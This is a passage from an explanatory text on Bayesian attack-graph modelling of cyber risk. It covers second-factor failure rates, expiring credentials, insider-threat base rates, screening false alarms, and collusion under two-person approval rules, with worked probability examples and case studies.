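Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts between April and September 2022. They estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of accounts with one, a reduction of 99.22%. The study did not assign second factors at random, so some of this difference may arise because companies that use them are also more careful in other ways.

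Another result from the same study fits the graph better because it is the probability that an attacker who has a password and tries it gets past the second factor. Among 7,861 accounts that had a second factor and whose leaked passwords attackers had tried, the second factor failed in 1.44% of cases. The rate was 1.66% for codes sent by text message and about 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app. If an attacker steals the password with probability 0.2, the second factor reduces his chance of entry to 0.2 × 0.0144, or about 0.003.

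Second factors fail more often against a determined attacker. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which second factors and similar login checks stopped 100% of automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. With a failure rate of 24%, the chance of entry is 0.2 × 0.24, or about 0.05. Both studies are old, and attackers have adapted. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that live deception, such as a phone call, frequently gets past ordinary second factors. For a valuable target, 0.24 is a better starting failure rate than 0.0144, though it may be too low.

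Accounts without a second factor can add more risk than failures of the second factor itself. Suppose a company believes that all its accounts have one, but 5% do not. The chance that a stolen password works is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0144, or about 0.064, which is more than four times the 0.0144 for full coverage. Sophos found no second factor in 59% of its cases, but these were all victims, so the share among all companies is probably lower.

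### Logins that expire

A stolen login stops working when its owner changes the password, the token expires or the company closes the account. The credential node therefore needs a time limit. If attackers take 24 hours on average to use a stolen token, and the delay is exponentially distributed, a token that lasts 8 hours has a probability of 1 − e^(−8/24), or 0.28, of still being valid when the attacker tries it. One that lasts 30 days is almost certain to work.

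The time limit matters even more when the attacker needs two logins at once. Suppose he steals each of two tokens with probability 0.2 in a year, at unrelated times, and each token lasts 8 hours. If he steals both, their 8-hour periods overlap with probability about 16/8,760, so he holds both at once with probability 0.04 × 16/8,760, or about 0.00007. A graph without time limits would give 0.04. If he steals both in the same campaign, though, the periods may well overlap.

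There is little evidence on how long stolen logins stay useful. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, for half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, the leak came within 95 days of the attack. This does not show that the attacker used the leaked login. SpyCloud, also drawing on Verizon, gives a median of seven leaks a year for small organisations. If seven leaks a year happen at random times, the chance of at least one in any 95 days is 0.84, whether or not an attack follows.

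Short limits help less against fast attackers. Mandiant found that the median delay when one criminal group passed its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Dunagan and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which every ticket disappeared immediately after login. An attacker starting from a typical machine could still reach more than 700 others within a day, because so many people kept logging in.

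Revoking one login may also come too late. Mandiant has seen attackers create administrator accounts that still work after password changes. Each such account needs its own node, with the stolen administrator login as its parent and a separate time limit.

### An insider or an outsider?

Suppose someone uses a database administrator's login to copy the customer records at night. The person may be an outsider who stole the login or the administrator herself. Either way, the login gives access to the same systems with the same permissions, so every later node in the graph has the same probability. Mandiant notes that intruders with legitimate credentials blend in with normal administrative work.

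The modeller can give the misuse node two parents, "an outsider uses her login" and "she misuses it herself". If their probabilities for the year are 0.01 and 0.002, and they do not happen together, the probability that an outsider is responsible for any misuse is 0.01/0.012, or 0.83. Learning that the login copied more files does not change this figure if both would have copied them. But if nine in ten outsiders would use an unfamiliar device and only one in ten insiders would, finding that the device was unfamiliar raises the probability of an outsider to 0.98.

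The distinction determines which defence works, because a password reset locks out the outsider but not the administrator, who receives the new password. It also affects the statistics, because Verizon leaves insider misuse out of its 13%. An investigator who mistakes a disloyal employee for a thief, or the reverse, puts the case in the wrong count.

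## Modelling an insider who acts alone

In the stolen-login example, a database administrator misused her own access with probability 0.002 a year. The risk from an insider depends mostly on this attempt probability, so the modeller has to decide where it enters the graph and which people it covers. The modeller then has to estimate it, often for an organisation that has never caught an insider.

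### A second starting point or a node for each role

One method gives the graph a second starting point, at which the attacker already holds an employee's privileges. Chinchani, Iyer and colleagues use this method in *Towards A Theory Of Insider Threat Assessment* and assume that the insider knows where the target is and how to reach it, so he does not have to explore the network first.

Each node in their graph is a computer or a person and holds "keys", their word for useful information or capabilities, such as a password or a set of records. Each arrow is a channel, such as a network connection or a telephone line. Using a channel has a low cost for someone with the right key and a high cost for someone without it.

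The main example is a dishonest bank teller who wants to get into the database of business accounts, which only the manager handles. The teller knows that the manager rarely installs security updates. He breaks into the manager's computer, uses the manager's credentials to obtain a session key from another server, and opens the database with that key. Updating the manager's computer prevents this attack.

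Chinchani and colleagues use costs because they think meaningful probabilities are much harder to determine. In a Bayesian attack graph, the two costs on an arrow become two rows of a conditional probability table. Suppose the break-in works with probability 0.7, and each of the next two steps works with probability 0.95 for someone who has the right key and 0.02 for someone who doesn't. The teller then reaches the database with probability 0.64, or 0.04 if the manager's computer is up to date. If the manager is the insider, the probability is 0.90 whether or not the computer is up to date.

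The insider's best attack is also hard to find in a graph with costs, because each key he collects changes the cost of later steps. Chinchani and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their exhaustive search was practical only up to about 15 nodes. A faster approximate method worked well for attacks of three or four steps and less well for longer ones. A Bayesian attack graph avoids this search by combining all the routes, but the modeller must then assume that the insider would try them all.

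Using an insider as the attack's starting point assumes that the insider exists. The second method instead adds a node for each role, such as "at least one teller turns hostile this year", with arrows to the privileges that the role holds. If each of the n people in a role turns hostile with probability r, independently of the others, the node is true with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n.

Suppose the bank has 40 tellers and two managers, and r is 0.001 for everyone. The table shows the chance per year that an insider reaches the business accounts:

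| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Through a teller | 2.5% | 0.15% |
| Through a manager | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Either | 2.7% | 0.33% |

After the update, the two managers are a slightly larger risk than the 40 tellers. A single "insider" node would not distinguish the two groups, just as a single careless-user node would not have distinguished the operators from the administrator at the electricity supplier.

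### Four kinds of people

People become a threat in different ways, and the probability for each kind applies to a different unit.

| Kind | What the probability applies to | What may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Joins with the intention to steal | Each new employee | Background checks, the value of the asset to outsiders |
| Turns against the employer later | Each employee in each year | Grievances, job offers, redundancies |
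| Accepts a bribe or gives in to a threat | Each approach by an outsider | The outsider's resources, the employee's debts or secrets |
| Makes a careless mistake | Each lure or each handling of data | Training, workload, technical safeguards |

The risk from people who join a company intending to harm it depends more on how many people the company hires than on how many it employs. If one new employee in 2,000 is an infiltrator, a company that hires 20 people a year has a 1% chance of hiring at least one infiltrator that year. If it hires 100, the chance is 5%, however many people already work there.

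To model bribery or threats, the graph needs an arrow from the outside attacker to the employee. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance in a year that a competitor tries to buy access. If it does, it approaches ten employees, and each accepts with probability 0.02. The chance that at least one accepts is 0.05 × (1 − 0.98^10), or 0.9%. If one employee reports an approach, the company knows that an attempt is under way, and the chance that at least one of the other nine has accepted rises to 17%. In a model that treats the ten employees as independent, the report would not change the probability for the other nine.

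An insider, in the sense used here, acts against their employer on purpose, so careless people do not count. Most of their mistakes are already in the graph as successful phishing messages or lost logins, and a separate "careless insider" node would count these twice. A mistake that does harm without an attacker, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong address, needs its own node.

Existing models rarely cover all four kinds. *Bayesian Network Models in Cyber Security* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 17 models. Of the four that dealt only with insiders, three covered malicious insiders and one covered both malicious and accidental ones. None of the 17 combined insiders with outsiders, so none could represent a bribe as an interaction between the two.

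### Estimating a rate from no known cases

Suppose a company with 300 employees has not found a hostile insider in ten years, or 3,000 person-years. This record doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each employee turns hostile with probability r a year, the chance of 3,000 person-years without a case is about e^(−3,000r). That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an event's probability after n trials without the event is about 3/n. If each person's annual probability of turning hostile is at the limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 100 people with access turns hostile within a year is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. For 20 people it is 2.0%.

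The limit is the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be much lower. If the modeller considered all rates equally likely before seeing the record, the average estimate afterwards is about 1 in 3,000. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty in the rate gives a risk of 3.2% for 100 people and 0.7% for 20. A modeller with good reason to think insiders are rare would use a prior that favours low rates and get lower figures still.

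The calculation also assumes that the company would have noticed an insider. If it notices only one case in five, ten clean years provide only 600 person-years of evidence, and the upper limit rises to 5 in 1,000.

| People with access | Average estimate, all cases noticed | Upper limit, all cases noticed | Upper limit, one in five noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 9.5% | 39% |

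The figures in each row differ by a factor of more than ten, so none of them is very reliable. The comparison between rows is more reliable. In every column, cutting access from 100 people to 20 reduces the risk to between a fifth and a quarter of its previous level, as long as the 20 are no more likely to become malicious than the rest.

Past years may also be a poor guide to the next one. A company whose data has become far more valuable may attract infiltrators and bribes it never faced before. Redundancies can raise everyone's rate at once. Suppose the rate is 0.5 in 1,000 in nine years out of ten and 5.5 in 1,000 in a year with redundancies, which averages 1 in 1,000. For 100 people, the annual risk is 5% in a normal year and 42% in a bad one. The long-run average of 8.6% is too high for a normal year and far too low for a bad one. A parent node for redundancies, with an arrow to every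 role, lets the company update the graph when it announces redundancies.

### What case collections can and cannot supply

Cases from other organisations could fill some of the gap. The best-known collection comes from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Chinchani and colleagues, a study by CERT and the US Secret Service found that money was the main motive in most insider attacks. CERT's later guide divides insider threats into fraud, theft of intellectual property and sabotage.

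These collections help in drawing the graph because they describe what insiders did and in what order, but they do not show how often employees become insiders. *A Bayesian Network Model for Predicting Insider Threats*, by Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues, points out that CERT's work describes known attackers without giving base rates for the general population.

Data on warning signs also needs to cover employees who don't offend. *Identifying at-risk employees*, which describes a model based on case studies, reports that in many insider crimes managers and coworkers had noticed stress, disgruntlement or other problems, but nobody raised an alarm. Suppose 1 in 1,000 employees is an insider in a given year, and 80% of insiders show such signs. If 10% of all employees show them, an employee with the signs has a 0.8% chance of being an insider that year. If 40% do, the chance is 0.2%. A modeller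 can't estimate the share of all employees who show the signs from a collection that contains only offenders.

Breach reports give insiders' share of attacks but not a rate per employee, which would also require the number of people who had access. Chockalingam and colleagues cite a 2016 IBM report in which insiders carried out 60% of attacks, 44.5% on purpose and 15.5% by accident. Chinchani and colleagues, by contrast, thought insider attacks might be less frequent than external ones. The share depends heavily on what counts as an attack. If a report included every automated attempt from the internet, the insiders' share would be close to zero.

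Every collection also leaves out the insiders whom nobody caught, and these probably differ from the recorded ones. Employers tend to notice sabotage because something stops working, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. If 100 saboteurs and 100 thieves were active, and their employers discovered 90% of the sabotage but only 30% of the thefts, the collection would contain 90 saboteurs and 30 thieves. A modeller relying on it would conclude that sabotage makes up three quarters of the cases when it makes up half, and would underestimate the number of thieves by 70%.

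### Scoring individual employees

A role node treats everyone in the role alike, so personal information might improve the estimate. Axelrad and colleagues built a Bayesian network to explore this. They started with 83 variables from earlier research and kept those that an employer could measure, that had a correlation of at least 0.15 with insider risk, and that added something new. Where no correlation was available, two of the researchers estimated one by judgement.

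The network connects stress, personality, hostility, job satisfaction and technical capability to a central node called "degree of interest", the person's relative risk of becoming an insider. That node affects how often the person breaks rules or mistreats colleagues at work. Eight variables with five levels each lead to the central node, so a full probability table would need 390,625 rows. Axelrad and colleagues split the eight into two groups of four and calculated a subtotal for each, which cut the size of the model file by over 90% with almost no effect on the predictions. The same method works in an attack graph when a node has too many parents.

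The researchers surveyed 486 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and tested whether the network could predict which of five levels of bad workplace behaviour each person would report. To encourage honest answers, they asked what proportion of people at work would do such things, on the theory that people expect others to behave as they do. No known insiders took part, and the survey did not measure degree of interest, capability or the events that cause stress.

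After the researchers adjusted the network to the survey, it predicted the wrong level for 65% of people on behaviour towards colleagues and for 62% on behaviour towards the employer. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, but some levels were more common than others, so always guessing the most common one would also have been wrong less often than that. Some links were much weaker in the survey than in earlier research. For example, the link between conscientiousness and behaviour towards the employer was −0.15 in the survey, compared with −0.52 in earlier research.

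The network's output could still help rank people. Suppose the highest-scoring fifth of employees are three times as likely to turn against their employer as the others. If the average rate is 1 in 1,000 a year, the rate would be 2.1 in 1,000 for the high scorers and 0.7 in 1,000 for everyone else. About 998 of every 1,000 high scorers would do nothing wrong that year.

#### False alarms

Even a very accurate screen has trouble with events this rare. Take one that flags 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 employees at a rate of 1 in 1,000:

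| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 insiders | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 others | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about 0.2% would be correct. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would increase it to 15%.

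An alarm still raises the probability that the person is a malicious insider from 0.1% to 1.8%. That could justify checking her recent downloads, but it would not justify suspending her.

If a second, independent screen with the same accuracy also flagged her, the probability would reach 24%. Two personality questionnaires would not be independent, because whatever caused an error in the first would probably cause the same error in the second. A questionnaire followed by a check of file activity would be closer to independent.

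### When the insider chooses

An insider can pick the easiest route, wait for a better moment, or decide that the risk isn't worth it. A fixed rate leaves out these choices and models his actions as random events, like the failure of a machine part. A defence may therefore work less well than the graph predicts if the insider goes around it, or better if he gives up.

#### Choosing a route

Chen, Kammüller and colleagues (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis Framework for Malicious Insider Threats*, separate the decision to attack from the attack itself. To model the decision, they turn one of CERT's diagrams of insider behaviour into a Bayesian network. In their example, an employee receives a job offer from another company with probability 0.1. The offer and his dissatisfaction affect whether he wants to steal. If he is very dissatisfied, the probability that he has a strong desire to steal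 is 0.6 if he plans to join a competitor and 0 if he does not.

Chen and colleagues concede that the real probabilities are difficult to obtain, and the 0.6 is only an illustration. If 5% of employees were very dissatisfied and about to join a competitor, a probability of 0.6 would mean that 3% of the whole staff had a strong desire to steal. That is 30 times the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 from the clean ten-year record. Wanting to steal and stealing therefore need separate nodes, and the step between them must have a low probability.

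The second stage is a Markov decision process, a model in which someone repeatedly chooses an action and chance determines the result. Each location has a probability that the insider gets in and a probability that somebody notices him. A program called PRISM finds the choices most likely to let him steal a file unnoticed. It uses model checking, which automatically examines everything a modelled system could do.

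In the worked example, the insider can get the file through an office or through a secretary. He enters the office with probability 0.6 and somebody notices him with probability 0.3, so he gets in unnoticed with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If he can then take the file unnoticed with probability 0.9, the whole route works unnoticed with probability of about 0.38. If the route through the secretary works unnoticed with probability 0.36, he chooses the office.

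Now the company installs a camera there, which raises the chance of noticing him to 0.5. His chance of success by the office route falls to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27, so he switches to the secretary and succeeds with probability 0.36. The camera has reduced the risk only from 0.38 to 0.36, but a model that kept him on the office route would show it falling to 0.27. Noisy-OR would overstate the risk, giving 0.60 before the camera is installed, because it lets him try the second route even after somebody has caught him on the first.

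Chen and colleagues assume that success and detection are independent, but a skilled insider is probably both more likely to succeed and harder to notice. Their framework also covers only malicious insiders, leaving people deceived by outsiders to future work.

#### Choosing whether to attack

Chen and colleagues' insider picks the best route once he has decided to attack. Game models also cover the decision to attack, by giving each participant something to gain or lose. In *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025), a defender and an outside attacker repeatedly try to seize control of a resource. Each move lowers the mover's payoff, and neither player can see who holds the resource until they make a move. An insider can take a share of what the defender holds. The defender doesn't know whether the insider is malicious and steals for himself, corrupt and sells to the attacker, or careless.

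The malicious insider steals only if the share of time for which the defender holds the resource is greater than the insider's cost of stealing. Better protection against outsiders can therefore make the asset more attractive to the insider and leave the defender worse off. Suppose the insider's cost is 0.7 and he can take up to half. If each of the defender's moves costs 0.625 times as much as the attacker's, the formulas of Jiao and colleagues give the defender control 69% of the time. The insider stays honest, and the defender's net benefit is 0.375 on a scale where permanent control at no cost is 1. If the defender's moves cost only 0.25 times as much as the attacker's, the defender holds the resource 75% of the time. The insider then takes half, and the defender's net benefit falls to 0.25.

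In this model, deterrence works only on the malicious insider. A careless employee isn't making a decision, and Jiao and colleagues assume that the attacker's bribe always exceeds what a corrupt insider loses by stealing. The bribery result depends on that assumption, since a company that could raise the loss above the bribe would deter him too. They also chose the payoffs and the probabilities of the three types themselves, so the model shows how incentives could interact but doesn't estimate how often real employees steal.

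In an attack graph, the attempt probability should depend on the defences an insider can see. Suppose the annual attempt rate is 1 per 1,000 people, made up of 0.6 who turn for their own gain, 0.3 who accept bribes and 0.1 who joined with intent. The company announces that it will review large downloads every week, which deters two thirds of the first group and nobody else. The rate falls to 0.6 per 1,000, and the annual risk from 100 people falls from 9.5% to 5.8%. A model with a fixed attempt probability would count the benefit of catching thieves but omit the benefit of deterring them.

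#### Employees who change over time

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) treats insider threat as a game that continues day after day. Each employee can be loyal, negligent, disgruntled or malicious, and can move between these states. Automated detectors and human reviewers together recommend a response to each employee, from no action to suspending their access. In the model, people give too much weight to immediate rewards and take greater risks when they feel they are losing. Repeated sanctions deepen that feeling, so false alarms could push some employees towards the behaviour that the system is meant to catch.

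The paper tests the system in a simulation based on artificial activity logs that CERT publishes for research, with five malicious users among 4,000. In its best result, the system intervened against 28.3% of the malicious users before any data left, and wrongly intervened against 1.54% of the others. That is 1.4 insiders stopped early and about 62 innocent people under some form of intervention, so about 2% of these interventions were correct. Two competing methods caught almost nobody in time. The system's average intervention against a malicious user came half a day after the first theft. The test's design set the proportion of malicious users, so it is not evidence of how common insiders are.

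The paper also proves an upper limit on the expected detection time, provided that a malicious user leaves evidence at some minimum average rate. It measures belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, so that pieces of evidence can be added together. Moving from a starting probability of 0.00125 to an alarm threshold of 0.75 takes 7.8 units. If an insider's activity adds at least 0.5 units a day on average, and never changes the total by more than 2 in one day, the expected detection time is at most (7.8 + 2)/0.5, or about 20 days. If he is careful enough to add only 0.05 a day, the limit is 196 days.

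A patient insider can therefore avoid detection for a long time by stealing slowly. The paper acknowledges this but argues that documented insiders do not seem to behave this way and tend to escalate on impulse. The documented cases are weak evidence for this claim, because an insider who copies a few files a week is less likely to be detected and documented.

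## Modelling collusion and two-person approval

A two-person rule makes an insider's theft less likely to succeed because a sensitive action needs a second person's approval. Suppose a database administrator can export customer records only if another administrator approves her request. In the graph, the node "the thief has the records" has an AND condition on two parents, "an administrator requests the export in order to steal" and "a colleague approves the request".

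Treating the approver as a second, independent insider underestimates the risk that two-person approval fails. If each administrator turns hostile with probability 0.001 a year, the rate used earlier for a lone insider, multiplying gives a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, that both are hostile. But whatever turned one of them may also have turned the other, and an honest colleague may approve a dishonest request without checking it properly.

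The graph must include the probability that the colleague approves, given that the requester is dishonest. Multiplying the two insider probabilities implicitly sets this conditional probability at 0.001, but the true value could easily be a hundred times higher.

### The beta-factor method

Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with backup equipment. Two pumps that each fail once in a thousand starts will fail together far more often than once in a million starts if they share a power supply. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, a paper on software in digital control systems, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) trace such common-cause failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever lets the cause reach both components. For two administrators, the shared cause might be a foreign intelligence officer, and the coupling mechanism a public staff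 page that lists them both.

The beta-factor method is the simplest way to calculate the effect. It assigns a share β of each component's failures to the common cause and assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of documentation for reliability software, puts it, that all components in the group then fail at once. If each person turns hostile with probability r, both do so with probability

βr + ((1 − β)r)²

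With r = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about one in ten thousand. Each administrator is as likely to be hostile as before, but the chance that both are hostile is about a hundred times what it would be if the two were hostile independently. The first term accounts for almost all of this probability, so the probability is roughly proportional to β.

To represent collusion in the graph, the modeller adds a common-cause node with probability 0.0001 and an arrow from it to each administrator. Each administrator also has a separate 0.0009 probability of turning hostile for her own reasons.

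The all-or-nothing assumption is tolerable for two people, but in a department of 20 it would mean that all 20 collude at once. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear power plants mostly use the Alpha Factor and Multiple Greek Letter models. These models have separate parameters for two components failing together, three failing together, and so on.

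### What two colleagues may have in common

A modeller who knows something about the staff can replace β with explicit causes. Their effects on the joint probability differ a great deal.

Suppose an outside recruiter approaches both administrators with probability 0.01 a year, and each independently accepts with probability 0.05. The recruiter then accounts for half of each administrator's 0.001 annual probability of turning hostile. The probability that both turn hostile is about 26 in a million a year, mostly from the recruiter persuading both (0.01 × 0.05²). The beta-factor method with β = 0.5 would give about 500 in a million, because it assumes that if one accepts, the other does too.

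Threats come closer to that assumption. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), which collects cases for managers of nuclear facilities, describes a 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, who then helped them take £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. The two-person rule did not prevent the robbery, but it made the thieves take hostages from two families instead of one.

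In the earlier example of redundancies, the rate of hostility was 0.5 in 1,000 in nine years out of ten and 5.5 in 1,000 in the tenth. The probability that two named people are both hostile is then 0.9 × 0.0005² + 0.1 × 0.0055², or about three in a million. This is only about three times what it would be if their hostility were independent, because the grievance is spread thinly over the whole staff. A grievance that strongly affects a few people can raise the probability far more. For example, two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards conspired to assassinate her in October 1984, a few months after the Indian government's operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. One had guarded her for years and the other had recently joined.

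**Family or friendship.** This cause of collusion is specific to a pair of people, and either may recruit the other. Arrows in both directions would create a loop, so it is simpler to add a node, "these two conspire", with an arrow to each person. Only pairs with a known tie need this node. Close ties also reduce the chance that a colleague reports a recruitment attempt. Bunn and Sagan mention Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants and told fellow union members, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." Apparently none of them reported him.

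**A manager can press a subordinate to approve a request.** The influence runs only from manager to subordinate, and the subordinate need not be hostile. If a manager turns hostile with probability 0.001 and the subordinate approves an improper request with probability 0.3, the manager gets the records with probability 0.0003, three times the beta-factor result. A company can remove this influence, and its arrow in the graph, by requiring an approver from outside the requester's chain of command.

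### Any two people among twenty

The one-in-a-million figure applies to two named people. If 20 administrators can request exports and any of them can approve, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs. If each administrator is hostile independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the 20 are hostile is about 1.9 in 10,000.

These two would still have to discover each other, and neither would advertise a plan to steal, so 1.9 in 10,000 overstates the risk from insiders who turn hostile separately. But it leaves out the insider who tries to recruit a partner. Suppose she approaches colleagues one at a time, and each accepts with probability 0.02, reports her with probability 0.3, or refuses and keeps quiet. She finds a partner before anyone reports her with probability 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. The chance that at least one of the 20 turns hostile is about 0.02, so the risk from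 recruitment is about 12 in 10,000. If each colleague reported her with probability 0.1 instead, it would be about 30 in 10,000, allowing for the chance that she runs out of colleagues to ask.

With a common cause, the probability that a hostile pair exists depends on how many people the cause affects. If a tenth of each person's risk comes from a cause that makes all 20 hostile at once, the probability is 2.5 in 10,000. If the same tenth comes from a tie with one particular colleague, such as a spouse or close friend, there are ten such pairs, and the probability is about 11.5 in 10,000.

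Restricting access therefore reduces the risk from chance pairs more than the risk from close pairs. Halving the group to ten people cuts the number of possible pairs from 190 to 45, so the risk from chance pairs falls by about three quarters. The number of close pairs falls only from ten to five, and the risk from them doesn't fall at all if the five pairs who lose access were never going to conspire.

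### A colleague who approves without checking

An insider can often get the second approval without an accomplice. If her colleague wrongly approves a malicious request with probability 0.05, the probability of an attack involving one insider and one deceived approver is 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000. This is fifty times the independent collusion figure and half the beta-factor figure.

Both calculations start from the same 0.001, so we can compare them without knowing how rare insiders are. Collusion is a greater risk than deception if β is higher than the approver's error rate, and a smaller one if β is lower.

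An insider can also try to give both approvals herself. A study of financial-sector fraud by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (2012) describes a lead software developer at a credit card company who guessed a colleague's password. He used the colleague's account to install a hidden program that credited him with reward points, and turned $300,000 worth into cash. A system that checks for two logins would accept an approval from a stolen account.

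Suppose a dishonest requester can use her colleague's login with probability 0.02. The approval node then has an OR condition over collusion, deception and the stolen login. With independent insiders, it is true with probability 1 − 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.07, once the requester is dishonest. With β = 0.1, the 0.999 becomes about 0.9, and the probability is 0.16. The table multiplies these by 0.001 and shows the effect of several changes:

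| Change | Thefts per 100,000 years, insiders independent | Thefts per 100,000 years, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 16 |
| Make the approver's login impossible to steal | 5 | 15 |
| Cut the approver's error rate from 0.05 to 0.005 | 3 | 12 |
| Remove the common cause | 7 | 6 |

Better checking by approvers removes well over half the risk if insiders turn hostile independently, but only about a quarter if a tenth of their risk of turning hostile is shared. The reduction is smaller because checking does not help when the approver is an accomplice.

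#### Who approves, and how often

The average error rate can hide large differences between approvers. Suppose the rate is 0.05 because one administrator in twenty approves everything and the others always check. An insider who can choose her approver will go to the careless one and succeed every time. If the system picks the approver at random, she succeeds about one time in twenty.

She may also try again, at little risk if nobody investigates refused requests. With ten requests and an independent 0.05 chance each time, at least one gets through with probability 0.40. If the company investigates half of all refused requests and catches her whenever it does, her chance of success is at most 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 0.10, however many times she tries.

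Adding a second approver helps less than it seems to. If two approvers each miss 5% of malicious requests and check independently, the probability that both miss one is 0.0025. If each relies on the other and misses 20%, that probability rises to 0.04, barely better than the 0.05 for a single careful approver. Bunn and Sagan found this kind of shirking in the US Army's handling of Nidal Hasan, the officer who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Several officers had seen warning signs, but each could leave the problem to someone else.

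#### Measuring whether approvers look

A company can estimate the error rate by submitting test requests that an attentive approver should refuse and counting how many go through. By the rule of three, 60 tests without a wrong approval show only that the rate is probably below 5%, and about 300 are needed to show that it is probably below 1%. A real insider will disguise her request better than most test requests are disguised, so the measured rate is likely to be too low.

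The tests must also come as a surprise. Bunn and Sagan report that the security contractor's managers at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding" and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses.

By 2012, a new intrusion detection system at Y-12 was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had largely stopped checking them. Three protesters passed through four layers of fences and hammered on a building that held weapons-grade uranium before anyone came to look. An administrator who receives 50 harmless requests a day may likewise approve the 51st without checking it, so the number of requests should be a parent of the error rate in the graph. Requiring approval for fewer actions could make each approval more reliable.

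In software companies, the second person is usually a colleague who reviews code changes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat Overview* (2022) lists a lack of code reviews among the weaknesses that helped insiders insert malicious code. This supports requiring a second person's approval, but the overview doesn't give the rate at which reviewers miss malicious code.

### How often recorded insiders have accomplices

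The largest count comes from CERT's collection of cases. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 malicious insiders:

| Kind of collusion | Insiders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one other insider | 128 | 11.5% |
| With at least one outsider | 238 | 21.3% |
| With both (included in the rows above) | 67 | 6.0% |

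Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14.0%. For another 123, the records did not show whether anyone had colluded.

The 11.5% is close to the β of 0.1 used above, but it is the share of insiders who had an accomplice anywhere in the organisation, while the β for a two-person rule counts only accomplices who can approve the action. If half of the accomplices could do so, β would be about 0.06. However, most of these organisations probably had no two-person rule covering the action, so the insiders had less reason to look for an accomplice. An insider who can't steal without an accomplice may look harder for one or give up on the theft.

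Differences in detection rates also distort the observed share. Suppose investigators catch a lone insider with probability 0.3 and catch a pair if either member gives them away, which happens with probability 0.51. An observed share of 11.5% would then correspond to a true share of about 7%. If pairs instead hide better by covering for each other, and investigators catch them with probability 0.15, the true share would be about 21%.

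The 2012 study of the financial sector found less internal collusion. Among 67 insider cases, the insider colluded only with other insiders in one, only with outsiders in nine and with both in three. Another 40 involved no collusion, and 14 were unclear. The Software Engineering Institute gives the share with any collusion as 16%, apparently by dividing the 13 cases by all 80 frauds in the study, including those by outsiders. Dividing by the 67 insider cases gives 19%. Four of the 67, or 6%, involved an accomplice inside the company. In the one case with purely internal collusion, the two insiders had access to different confidential material, so they could take more together than either could alone.

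The same study suggests that deception is common. About half of the insiders whose role was known were managers or other senior staff, but only one collusion case involved anyone at that level. When managers drew other employees into a fraud, they did so "largely without the non-managers' knowledge". The study doesn't report how often this happened, so the 0.05 can't be estimated from it, but its findings are a good reason to include the deceived approver in the graph.

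### Nuclear security and collusion

A nuclear facility has stronger reasons than a bank to plan for several insiders at once, yet Bunn and Sagan found that many nuclear security systems assume only one. A survey covered nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most of the experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group of insiders, and only a few called a group "somewhat credible".

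Bunn and Sagan argue that this is a mistake, because insider conspiracies "routinely occur". They point to a 1998 conspiracy at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities, in which insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. They also cite a database in which conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes.

The database comes from *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study of 62 reported incidents for the US Department of Energy. Ten percent of 62 is about six cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 20%, so the agreement with CERT's 11.5% is weaker evidence than it looks. Bunn and Sagan say the thefts in this database were from guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry, and guards committed 41% of them. Giving the guard or approver a lower insider rate than everyone else, because the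 company trusts them more, would go against this evidence.

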